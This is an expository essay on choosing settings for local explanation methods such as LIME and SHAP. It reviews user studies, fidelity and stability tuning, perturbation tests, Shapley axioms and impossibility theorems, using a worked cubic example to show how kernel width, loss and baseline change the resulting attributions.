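Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people online and showed them sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens, a subject nobody has prior knowledge of. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change to the input would affect its correctness. In each of the six experiments, between 52 and 70 people passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

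In rule sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines, each additional line added about one second to people's response time, and each newly defined concept added about six seconds. People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a recurring combination of conditions had its own name than when the rules spelled it out each time. Naming a repeated phrase is a standard way to shorten a description, so a version can count as simpler when measured by length alone and still take people longer to use.

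None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded those who failed the practice questions, so difficulty was more likely to slow participants down than to cause errors. The experiments are good evidence that different kinds of complexity slow careful readers by different amounts, but they don't show that a ten-line explanation causes more mistakes than a two-line one.

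Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether simplicity helps people work with a model. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first two experiments, the model used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its coefficients. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the predictions were the same in all but one case, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

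People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its coefficients. Their estimates would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely.

Simplicity did not help people catch errors either. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who did not see them, and the number of features made no strong difference. The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where people made their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except when people were warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues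 suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself.

In both studies, people saw the actual rules or coefficients behind the predictions. A local surrogate only approximates the model, so a short explanation may also leave out something important.

In the anchors paper's user study, people predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort when they had anchors than when they had linear explanations or no explanation. This is evidence for rules that make their coverage clear, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the rules and the linear explanations also differed in form and in the information they gave.

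## Can a fidelity score or automatic tuning pick the settings?

One obvious way to choose the settings is to try many and keep the ones whose surrogate matches the model best. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos treat a close match, or high fidelity, as the mark of a trustworthy explanation, and several methods automate the search for it. Most measure fidelity by R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant, and a negative value means it does worse.

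### How the tuning methods work

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) note in *OptiLIME* that widening LIME's kernel tends to lower R², because f is less linear over a larger region, but makes repeated runs agree more closely. The user sets a target R², and OptiLIME searches for the largest width that reaches it, which should give the most stable explanation at that level of fidelity. In a case study on predicting deaths from health-survey data, they set the target at 0.9, which they call reasonable, and the search took just over two minutes per person on a laptop.

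The user still has to choose the target, and the same target produces different widths for different people. In the case study, an extra year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old but only 0.79 to that of a 49-year-old. Visani and colleagues attribute this gap to differences between the two individuals. But the 65-year-old's explanation also used a slightly wider neighbourhood, which could account for some of the gap.

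Gaudel and colleagues choose the width with the highest R². Their method, S-LIME, draws points from a distribution whose spread is the width. For a neural network that classifies time series, the best average R² rose from 0.10 with LIME to 0.73 with S-LIME on one dataset, and from 0.44 to 0.87 on another. Models built from decision trees showed no consistent gain. The best width also varied greatly between inputs. For three time series given to the same network, it was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

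Tan and colleagues' method, GLIME, also builds the kernel into the sampling. They ran LIME and GLIME with different random seeds and compared the lists of the 20 most important image segments. The score for two lists was the number of segments in both divided by the number in either. At a width of 0.25, LIME scored only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME gave stable lists with 200 to 400. One version of GLIME only computes LIME's explanation faster, but another samples around the input itself and converges to a different surrogate.

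HF-LIME, the spline method of Shrestha and colleagues, had an error 64.8% lower than LIME's on average. LEMON, which samples in the same way but keeps a linear surrogate, had an error 47% lower than LIME's. Most of the improvement therefore came from sampling in the region where Shrestha and colleagues tested the surrogates, and the rest came from the spline's greater flexibility.

### Fidelity in the running example

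In the running example, the best linear surrogate differs from f by x1³ − 3s²x1. The mean square of this gap is

15s⁶ − 18s⁶ + 9s⁶ = 6s⁶,

which shrinks to zero with s. Choosing the width with the lowest squared error therefore always selects the smallest neighbourhood on offer. R² might seem fairer, because it divides the error by the variance of f, which also shrinks.

| Width s | Squared error | R² | Coefficient of x1 |
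|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.94 | −2.25 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 17.9 | 0.18 | +1.32 |
| 2 | 384 | 0.46 | +9 |
| 4 | 24,576 | 0.57 | +45 |

R² falls to a minimum of 0.13 near s = 1.05 and then climbs towards 0.6, because a rising line captures much of the cubic's upward trend over a wide region. These values measure how straight f is at each scale, but we can't tell from them which scale the user asked about. A score of 0.94 at s = 0.5 is of little use to someone who wants to know what happens when x1 changes by 2.

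The rise in R² also violates OptiLIME's assumption that R² falls steadily as the width grows. With a target of 0.9, its rule would pick s = 0.56, which gives x1 a coefficient of −2.06. With a target of 0.5, two widths match exactly, 0.79 (coefficient −1.14) and 2.32 (coefficient +13.1). R² exceeds the target at every width above 2.32, so there is no largest width that meets it. Visani and colleagues checked their assumption on a toy dataset with one feature. On the wine data, Gaudel and colleagues found that LIME's R² could rise with the width, because the narrowest kernels gave empty explanations.

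A surrogate with a high R² can also have a poor coefficient. Suppose the model were x1³ − 3x1 + 10x2. At s = 1 the best surrogate would be 10x2, with an R² of 0.94, although it would describe the effect of x1 as badly as before. The score would be high only because x2 accounts for most of the variance.

### The score has its own neighbourhood and loss

Anyone who computes a fidelity score has to choose the points at which to compare f and g and how to measure the gap between them. The next table shows the squared error of surrogates fitted at three widths, each tested at all three.

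| Tested at | Fitted at s = 0.5 | Fitted at s = 1 | Fitted at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 0.09 | 1.36 | 31.7 |
| s = 1 | 11.1 | 6 | 87 |
| s = 2 | 890 | 708 | 384 |

Each surrogate has the best score on the neighbourhood where the analyst fitted it, because least squares picks the surrogate with the lowest squared error on those points. Using the score to choose a neighbourhood is therefore circular, and so is using it to choose a loss. At s = 1.2, the surrogate in which x1 raises the output scores better on squared error, while the one in which x1 lowers it scores better on absolute error.

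Published comparisons often test each method on different points. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, fit a surrogate to pairs of points just either side of a classifier's decision boundary. Across 18 classifiers, their best version had an average R² of 0.906, against 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. But they tested each method on points from its own neighbourhood, so the scores don't show which surrogate would fit best on the same points. When Tan and colleagues varied the radius of the test region, different sampling distributions performed best at different radii. They advise users to pick a distribution that suits the radius they care about.

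A fidelity score also depends on whether the test points are artificial or realistic. In *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) compare two definitions of fidelity. The usual one tests an explanation on perturbed points around its input. Their "mirrored" version tests how well the explanations of nearby inputs predict the model's output at a real data point. They argue that the usual version can give a surrogate a better score for fitting the model's erratic behaviour where no real data lie.

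In the earlier model h = f + 5(x1 − x2), the inputs x1 and x2 are always equal in real data. At s = 1, if x1 and x2 are sampled independently, the surrogate x2 has a squared error of 56 and the surrogate 5x1 − 4x2 has a squared error of 6. On realistic points both have an error of 6, so the score can't be used to choose between them.

### Perturbation tests

Other tests compare explanations without using a surrogate's predictions. They change the features that an explanation ranks highest, or lowest, and measure how far the model's output moves. Han and colleagues ran two versions of these tests on 100 predictions. The binary version set the chosen features to zero, and the continuous version added Gaussian noise to them.

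For a neural network that predicts life expectancy, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best under binary changes, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best under continuous ones. Han and colleagues found the same pattern on other models and on a credit dataset.

The earlier linear model, 3x1 − 2x2 at x1 = −1 and x2 = 4, shows why. Setting x1 to zero changes the output by 3, and setting x2 to zero changes it by 8, so an explanation that ranks x2 first scores higher on the binary test. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to x1 changes the output by 2.4 on average, and adding the same noise to x2 changes it by 1.6, so an explanation that ranks x1 first scores higher on the continuous test.

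In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a similar split for linear models in general, using a standard test that removes the most important features first. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients are among the best methods when the tester replaces the removed features with zeros, while SmoothGrad is among the best when the tester adds uniform noise.

They also ranked more than 15 methods on photographs and found that the ranking changed with how they removed pixels. The reverse test, which starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, gave more stable rankings, but 80% of its score came from images far from anything in the training data. Agreement between versions of a test is therefore weak evidence that the test measures the right thing.

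Even two tests that remove features in the same way can rank them differently. Suppose a classifier gives a complaint a score of 0.5 if it contains "refund" or "reimburse" (or both), plus 0.4 if it contains "urgent". One complaint contains all three words. Keeping only "refund" gives a score of 0.5 and keeping only "urgent" gives 0.4, so "refund" ranks higher on a test of sufficiency. But "urgent" ranks higher on a test of whether the model depends on the word, because deleting it lowers the score by 0.4, while deleting "refund" changes nothing as long as "reimburse" remains.

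In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that these two criteria and a third, based on prediction error, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They argue that the word "faithful" doesn't specify which comparisons count or how to combine them, so whoever picks a criterion has to justify it by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

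Some tests favour a method because the test and the method share a formula. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of checking whether the attributions add up to the change in the model's output, which some methods guarantee by design. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap across 32 datasets. Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in output, often scored between 0.98 and 1 on a test that also perturbs features and records the change. The table gives the paper's average scores for cases that every model classified correctly, on tasks where the models' F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) were between 90% and 95%.

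| Score | Better when | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | Higher | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Selectivity, a second faithfulness score | Lower | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Average sensitivity to small input changes | Lower | 0.18 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

KernelSHAP beats LIME on the first measure of faithfulness and loses narrowly on the second.

### Why stability is no substitute

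LIME is the most stable method in that table and has the lowest faithfulness estimate. High stability with low faithfulness is easy to produce, because an explanation that gives every feature a coefficient of zero for every input is perfectly stable. Pereira and colleagues used a width of 0.1 with a ridge penalty, the combination that gave Gaudel and colleagues empty explanations, so shrunken coefficients may account for some of LIME's stability here.

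Khadka and colleagues report clearer cases. In one, LIME picked the same five features every time they slightly changed the input to a neural network trained on credit data. This gave LIME a perfect stability score, but its R² was only 0.385.

Agreement between runs doesn't determine the width in the running example either, because with exact integrals instead of random points, every run gives the same result at any given width. With random points, a wider neighbourhood can make the results less stable. If n points are drawn directly from the Gaussian neighbourhood, the standard error of the x1 coefficient is about 6.5s²/√n. For 5,000 points that is 0.02 at s = 0.5 and 0.37 at s = 2, and the error also grows as a proportion of the coefficient. The trade-off behind OptiLIME therefore depends on the model and on how LIME samples, since a narrow kernel gives most of LIME's points almost no weight.

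### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by explaining a model whose workings they know. Gaudel and colleagues did this with logistic regressions and decision trees, and counted how many of the features each model uses appeared in the explanation. For a logistic regression on criminal-justice data, S-LIME found all of them and LIME found 52%. Explanations of time series models best matched the features in use at the width with the highest R². This is good evidence that R² can guide the choice of width when the goal is to find those features.

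However, knowing a model completely doesn't settle which explanation is right. We know everything about the running example, yet the importance of its two features at the origin depends on how we define importance.

| Definition of importance | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the input | −3 | 1 |
| Least-squares coefficient at s = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of the variance of f at s = 1 | 86% | 14% |
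| Change in output when the feature is set to zero | 0 | 0 |

A benchmark built on this function would have to treat one of these rows as the correct answer, and methods that compute that row would then score better. Even for linear models, Han and colleagues had two candidates for the correct answer, the weights and the weights times the inputs. They preferred the weights, which is reasonable for a user who wants to predict the effect of changing an input, but a user who wants to divide the present output among the features has more reason to choose the weights times the inputs.

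Testing explanations against known answers works best where every reasonable definition agrees on the answer. If a model ignores a feature, the explanation should give that feature no importance, and a method that fails this test is faulty. But adding an unused third feature to the running example wouldn't narrow the choice of width, because its coefficient would be zero at every width.

### Tuning for a stated purpose

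Tuning is much more useful once the user has a definite question. Suppose an engineer wants to know how the model responds to independent Gaussian measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each feature, and the harm from a wrong estimate grows with the square of the error. This fixes the neighbourhood at s = 0.5 and the loss as squared error. The best linear surrogate is then −2.25·x1 + x2, and the engineer can compare methods fairly on new points drawn from the same Gaussian.

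The remaining decisions are mostly technical, and software can make them well. Visani and colleagues recommend dropping LIME's ridge penalty, since the model's outputs contain no noise for it to smooth. Drawing points directly from the neighbourhood avoids empty explanations. The engineer can also calculate how many points to use, and about 1,050 would reduce the standard error of the x1 coefficient to 0.05.

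If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead, the same precision would take about 270,000 points. The engineer could tell from the R² of 0.46 that even the best linear surrogate misses more than half of the variance, which more points wouldn't fix. A curve or a spline for x1 would describe the model better.

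## Can axioms or theorems fix the settings?

The engineer in the last example could choose the settings because the purpose was clear. Many users have no such purpose and just want the right explanation. For them, researchers have tried stating conditions, or axioms, that any good explanation should meet, and proving that only one explanation meets them all.

### SHAP's axioms

The best-known attempt is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They objected that LIME's loss, kernel and complexity measure are chosen heuristically, and looked for axioms to replace these choices.

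SHAP's surrogate is linear in zeros and ones that record which of the d features are present:

g(z′) = φ0 + φ1·z′1 + … + φd·z′d.

The coefficient φi is the credit that feature i receives. Lundberg and Lee require three things of these credits:

- Local accuracy: φ0 and the credits add up to the model's output at the input.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets no credit.
- Consistency: suppose the model changes so that adding a feature raises the output by at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. That feature's credit must not fall.

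Using results from game theory, they conclude that only the Shapley values meet all three. If v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, then

φi = Σ [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. In words, add the features one at a time in every possible order, record how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and take the average.

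Lundberg and Lee then work backwards to settings that make a regression return these credits. The complexity penalty is zero, the loss is squared error, and a point with k of the d features present gets the weight

π(k) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k)·k·(d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly with no features present and with all of them. With four features, this kernel looks quite unlike LIME's default:

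| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's default weight | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Shapley kernel | infinite | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | infinite |

LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the input, but the Shapley kernel gives a point with every feature removed as much weight as the input itself, so it doesn't measure closeness.

### How the regression divides the credit

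The earlier text with the words A and B shows the calculation. The model returned 0.999 with both words, 0.40 with A alone, 0.98 with B alone and 0.60 with neither. The infinite weights set φ0 to 0.60 and make the two credits add up to 0.999 − 0.60 = 0.399. Only one unknown remains, and the regression chooses it to minimise the squared error at the two one-word texts, which have equal weight:

(φA + 0.20)² + (φA − 0.019)².

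The minimum is at φA = −0.09, the average of −0.20 (the effect of adding A to an empty text) and +0.019 (the effect of adding A when B is already there). B gets 0.49. Limiting the explanation to one feature would instead put the whole 0.399 on B, which is why the complexity penalty has to be zero.

The axioms determine the credits but not the settings used to compute them. With two features, minimising the fourth power of the error gives the same credits as minimising squared error, but minimising absolute error gives no single answer, because every value of φA from −0.20 to +0.019 minimises it.

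The sign of A's coefficient also depends on the kernel. Suppose an exponential kernel multiplies a text's weight by w for each removed word. The least-squares coefficient of A is then (0.019 − 0.20w)/(1 + w), which is positive if w is below 0.095 and negative if it is above. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, reports that the Shapley kernel and LIME's exponential kernel divide the credit for non-linear effects differently. Anyone who accepts the axioms has a reason to report −0.09 and no longer needs to choose a kernel width.

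### Other axioms, other answers

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a gap in the uniqueness claim. Lundberg and Lee had treated symmetry as redundant. Symmetry requires that features with interchangeable roles get equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi's counterexample is the model x1·x2·x3 with all three features equal to 1. Adding the features in one fixed order meets all three of SHAP's axioms but gives almost all the credit to the last feature, whereas the Shapley values give each feature a third.

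Adding symmetry to the list of axioms repairs the theorem, but the analyst then has to justify symmetry. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) cites a theorem by Weber showing that, without symmetry but with the other standard axioms and a monotonicity condition, the permitted rules are exactly the averages over feature orders, with any choice of probabilities. In the two-word example, A's credit is −0.20 when A comes first and +0.019 when it comes second, so its average credit is negative if the A-first order has a probability above 9% and positive if the probability is lower. Equal probabilities are a sensible default when nothing distinguishes the features, but they are less obviously right when one feature causes another, as education affects income.

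Linearity, which requires a feature's credit in a sum of models to equal the sum of its credits in each model, can also be disputed. A model with ten features has 1,023 non-empty combinations of features, and the Shapley values compress the outputs for all of them into ten numbers. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) attributes some of the lost information to linearity. With three or more features, the outputs for some combinations can be changed so that every Shapley value stays the same but the best order for adding the features, the one that raises the output fastest, changes. An analyst who cares about that order therefore has a reason to reject the axiom. The result doesn't show that another list would serve every user better, because any list of ten numbers would lose most of the information in 1,023.

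Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy the standard axioms when features are continuous. They prove uniqueness for two competing methods by adding different requirements. Both proofs assume linearity, symmetry, no credit for unused features, and indifference to the features' units and zero points. One also requires that, if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not reduce its credit. This leads to Baseline Shapley, which replaces a removed feature with its value at a reference input called the baseline. The other instead requires credit in proportion to the features' values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. This leads to Integrated Gradients.

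For the model (x1 + x2)³ at x1 = 5 and x2 = 1, with a baseline of zero, Baseline Shapley gives credits of 170 and 46, and Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. For a model that returns the smaller of x1 and x2, at the same input, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x2, while Baseline Shapley gives each feature half. (The paper prints 2.5 and −1.5 for Baseline Shapley here, but its formula gives 0.5 and 0.5.) Each additional axiom sounds reasonable, but no method can satisfy both sets.

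### What it means to remove a feature

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so computing v(S) requires a rule for replacing missing features. Lundberg and Lee state their theorem for a given rule, and it holds whichever rule is used.

In the running example, suppose the analyst removes x1 by setting it to a baseline value and keeps the baseline for x2 at zero. The model is the sum of a part that uses x1 and a part that uses x2, so the credit for x1 is the output at the input minus the output with x1 replaced. If the analyst instead draws replacements from reference data, the credit is measured against the average output.

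| What replaces x1 | Average output after replacement | Credit for x1 |
|---|---|---|
| The value 1 | −2 | +2 |
| The value 2 | +2 | −2 |
| Gaussian, mean 0, any spread | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian, mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | −1.25 | +1.25 |
| Gaussian, mean 1, standard deviation 1 | +1 | −1 |

Having x1 at 0 raises the output by 2 compared with an input where x1 is 1, but lowers it by 2 compared with an input where x1 is 2. Both statements are true, and both sets of credits satisfy every axiom, including symmetry. Integrated Gradients gives the same credits as SHAP here, so choosing between the rival axioms wouldn't settle which input to compare against.

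In the last two rows, the reference data are centred on 1 and the credit is 2 − 3τ², where τ is the data's standard deviation. The axioms remove the kernel width, but the spread of the reference data can still reverse the credit's sign, as the kernel width could.

Another choice is whether the replacements should respect correlations between features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes three definitions of v(S): insert a single reference value for each absent feature, average over reference values regardless of the remaining features, or average only over cases that share the remaining features' values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the last, conditional version, but approximate it by assuming that features are independent.

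Sundararajan and Najmi show that the conditional version can credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose f = y², the input is x = 5 and y = 5, and almost all other cases have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2. Knowing that x is 5 reveals that y is 5, so x and y each get about 11.25 in credit. They also trained a linear model on data about diabetes patients. The model used only three of ten features, but the conditional version gave credit to the other seven, which would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the model uses sex.

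Sundararajan and Najmi also show that if every value in the input is unique in the data, as is common with continuous measurements, all the features get exactly equal credit, whatever the model does, because any one value identifies the case completely. Treating nearby values as matches avoids this, but someone must then choose how wide a window counts as nearby, just as they must choose a kernel width. The credits changed between a window of 0.1 standard deviations and one of 0.2, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to pick the window.

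The conditional version does have a use. In the earlier example where x1 and x2 are always equal in real data, it gives the same explanation for f and for h = f + 5(x1 − x2), which have the same output on every real case. A single baseline of x1 = x2 = 1 gives credits of 2 and −1 for f, but −3 and 4 for h. These credits correctly reflect how the two functions differ, but that difference is irrelevant to someone who will only use them on real cases.

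Sundararajan and Najmi regard the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. For an applicant refused a loan, they suggest a baseline with the same age as the applicant, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant could change. This is good advice, but it bases the choice on the applicant's situation rather than on the axioms.

Nor do the axioms determine which output to explain. In the two-word example, A's credit still has opposite signs in probability and log-odds.

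### Credit from parts of the model not in use

Even with independent features and exact calculation, SHAP may not answer the user's question. Amoukou and Brunel show this for piecewise linear models, which apply a different linear formula in each of several box-shaped regions. They prove that a feature's Shapley value is a sum over all the regions, so the formulas for regions that don't contain the input can contribute to it.

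In their main example, the output is x1 + x2 if x6 is at most 0, and x3 + x4 otherwise. Suppose the features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the input has x1 = x3 = 1, x2 = x4 = 0 and x6 = −0.5. The model uses the first formula for this input, so changing x3 alone has no effect on the output. But calculating the Shapley value of x3 also involves removing x6, which means replacing it with random values. Half of these are positive and switch the model to the second formula. Averaging over the orders of removal gives x3 a credit of 0.25, compared with 0.75 for x1.

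Amoukou and Brunel call x3 irrelevant both locally and globally, but by "globally" they mean only that x3 doesn't define the boundaries between regions. The model does use x3 elsewhere. Their theorem shows that SHAP's credits describe a comparison with other cases, some of which fall under another formula, so the credits don't tell a user what would happen if only x3 changed. When features are independent, a feature that f never uses still gets no credit, so the theorem doesn't show that SHAP reports influence where the model has none.

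They also tested how often each method's top two features were the two in the active formula, leaving out the switch. SHAP scored 41%, LIME 53% and their own method, R-LOCO, 97%. SHAP's score is puzzling, because guessing would give 40%, and exact Shapley values for this model should score about 80%. Much of the reported failure therefore probably comes from something other than the theorem. The benchmark also counts only features in the active formula as important, although Amoukou and Brunel write that variable importance has no ground truth.

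### No free lunch

Han and colleagues, who put eight explanation methods into one table of neighbourhoods and losses, approached the choice from the other side. They proved that no explanation is best everywhere. They measure how badly the whole family G of simple models fits f by

d(f, G) = the smallest worst-case loss that any g in G can achieve over all inputs.

Their "no free lunch" theorem states that, however well a surrogate fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood of the same input in which its largest loss is at least d(f, G). The proof takes three steps:

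1. Take the surrogate g and find the input, anywhere at all, where its loss is largest.
2. Define the new neighbourhood as the straight line from x to that worst input.
3. The largest loss on this line is g's worst loss over all inputs. No member of G has a smaller worst loss than d(f, G), so g's can't be smaller either.

The running example shows how little this implies for a particular user. The surrogate −2.25·x1 + x2, fitted at s = 0.5, is off by at most 0.25 while x1 is between −1 and 1. If x1 is restricted to values between −3 and 3, the neighbourhood in the proof extends to x1 = 3 or −3, where the surrogate is off by 24.75. That error is irrelevant to someone asking about changes in x1 of up to 1.

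The theorem guarantees that some bad neighbourhood exists, but not that a user would reasonably choose it. It also concerns the largest loss, and the average loss on the same line could be much smaller. If f is in G, then d(f, G) is zero and the theorem gives no useful bound. For example, a linear surrogate can match a linear model everywhere. The theorem does rule out a single surrogate that fits a non-linear model well in every neighbourhood, so a claim to have the best explanation must specify a neighbourhood.

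### Model recovery

Han and colleagues base their proposal on the case where the theorem rules nothing out. They argue that if f is in G, the explanation should be f itself. A method passes this test, called model recovery, if it returns f under some distribution of the kind of noise it uses. They recommend methods that add continuous noise, such as SmoothGrad and C-LIME, for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion for features that are inherently binary.

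The test exposes real faults. Suppose the model is sin(πx), the surrogate family contains functions of the form sin(wx), and the input is x = 1. The model outputs zero at both x = 1 and x = 0. A method that only switches the feature on and off, by setting it to 1 or 0, therefore measures no effect and can't recover the model, however many samples it uses.

But requiring model recovery doesn't determine the width. C-LIME recovers a linear model at every width, so it meets this requirement at both s = 0.5 and s = 2, even though the coefficient of x1 in the running example is −2.25 at the first width and +9 at the second. The requirement doesn't determine the loss either, because absolute error and squared error are both zero when the surrogate matches the model. Han and colleagues accept this limit and leave the user to find the neighbourhood "most suitable in the given context".

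Model recovery also conflicts with SHAP's axioms. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, SHAP credits each feature with its weight times the difference between its value and its mean, whereas model recovery requires the weight alone. As with weights and weights times inputs, each suits a different question, but nobody can adopt both requirements for the same list of numbers.

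### What the impossibility theorems establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) examine what a user can infer about a model from its credits in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. They study methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its average output over the reference data.

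The user sees only the credits and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour, such as whether slightly raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no decision rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing when the class of models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. A rule's lowest rate of correct answers among models for which one hypothesis holds, plus its lowest rate among models for which the other holds, is at most 100%, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

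A pair of models shows why. Compare the running example with

x1³ − 3x1 + x2 replaced by 3x1 − 5x1³ + x2,

and explain both at the origin against a baseline of x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Both models return 0 at the origin and −2 at the baseline, so x1 gets a credit of +2 and x2 gets 0 in both. Yet near the origin the running example falls as x1 rises, with slope −3, and the other model rises with slope +3. A rule that sees only the credits has to treat the two models alike. If it answers "rises" with probability p, it is right about one with probability p and about the other with probability 1 − p.

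The theorem is a worst-case result that assumes a rich class of models. If the user knows that f is linear and that x1 is above its baseline, they can infer the sign of x1's slope from the sign of its credit. The theorem also doesn't cover every method. LIME's coefficients generally don't add up as completeness requires, and a nonzero gradient gives the right direction for small enough changes.

The paper's theorem starts from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, and shows that these properties don't justify conclusions about local behaviour. Summaries often overstate this result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, for example, describes the paper as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable.

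Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once a user has defined the task, querying the model repeatedly can work better than a complicated attribution method. In the running example, a user can learn what happens when x1 rises from 0 to 0.5 just by computing f(0.5, 0) = −1.375.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that some nearly duplicate others. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, a ranking that covers every pair and stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of the models. The proof takes only a few lines, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it. The theorem has no bearing on the kernel width when an analyst explains a single fixed f, because the ranking then has to be faithful to only one model.

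### Why the choice returns in the premises

Once an analyst has fixed the model, input, features, sampling, loss, kernel and complexity measure, finding the best surrogate is a calculation. "The coefficient of x1 is −2.25 at s = 0.5" and "the coefficient of x1 is +9 at s = 2" are both provable statements about the same function. To prefer one, an analyst needs a further premise about what the explanation should do, and the formula for f doesn't contain that premise.

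A uniqueness theorem supplies such premises as axioms. It proves that if an explanation satisfies the axioms, it must be the one the theorem identifies. Someone who dislikes that conclusion can reject an axiom without contradicting any fact about the model. For example, Sundararajan and Najmi's two rival theorems are both valid, yet they recommend different methods.

Moving the choice from settings to axioms can still help, because most people will find it easier to judge whether interchangeable features deserve equal credit than whether a kernel width should be 0.75√d. Theorems can also show that a set of requirements is inconsistent, or that a requirement that looks harmless has unwelcome consequences. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that no method is free of assumptions, and argues that stating the axioms turns a dispute that no experiment could resolve into a modelling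 decision.

The argument would fail if some set of axioms were both strong enough to leave a single explanation and too compelling to reject. The most compelling candidate is that a feature the model never uses should get no credit. As noted earlier, this axiom can't narrow the choice of width, and it can't narrow the choice of baseline in the table above either. The axioms that do leave a single explanation, such as proportional credit or a fixed rule for removing features, have reasonable alternatives. This doesn't prove that no one will find better axioms, but they would have to rule out either −2.25 or +9 for every user, even though each is the best linear summary of f for some user.

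### The gradient as a natural limit

One could argue that zero width is special, because most of the other choices stop mattering as the neighbourhood shrinks to a point. In the running example, the coefficient of x1 is 3s² − 3 with a Gaussian neighbourhood, 1.8s² − 3 with a uniform one, and 1.39s² − 3 with absolute error. All three approach the gradient, −3, as s approaches zero. The output scale also matters less, because switching from probabilities to log-odds at a single point multiplies every slope by the same positive number, which changes neither the signs nor the ranking.

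Taking the limit is the strongest case for a mathematical answer, because this single step removes several arbitrary choices. But it is itself a choice of width, and the right one for a user who asks about very small changes. In the running example, the gradient predicts the effect of changing x1 to within 10% for changes up to about 0.55, and gets the direction right up to about 1.73. For a change of 2, it predicts a fall of 6, but the output rises by 2. We can't work out from the limit how large a change the user has in mind. We also can't judge from the gradient alone how far to trust it, because that depends on how fast the slope changes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) finds that gradients become informative once slopes and curvature have known bounds.

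The limit also doesn't settle which features to use. If the analyst describes the same inputs by x1 and the total t = x1 + x2, the model becomes x1³ − 4x1 + t, and the slope in x1 is −4 instead of −3, because holding the total fixed means lowering x2 as x1 rises. For decision trees, the limit is zero at almost every input.

### When all reasonable settings agree

In some cases the choice provably makes no difference. If f is linear and the surrogate uses the same features without a penalty, every kernel width and every loss that is zero only for a perfect match gives the same coefficients.

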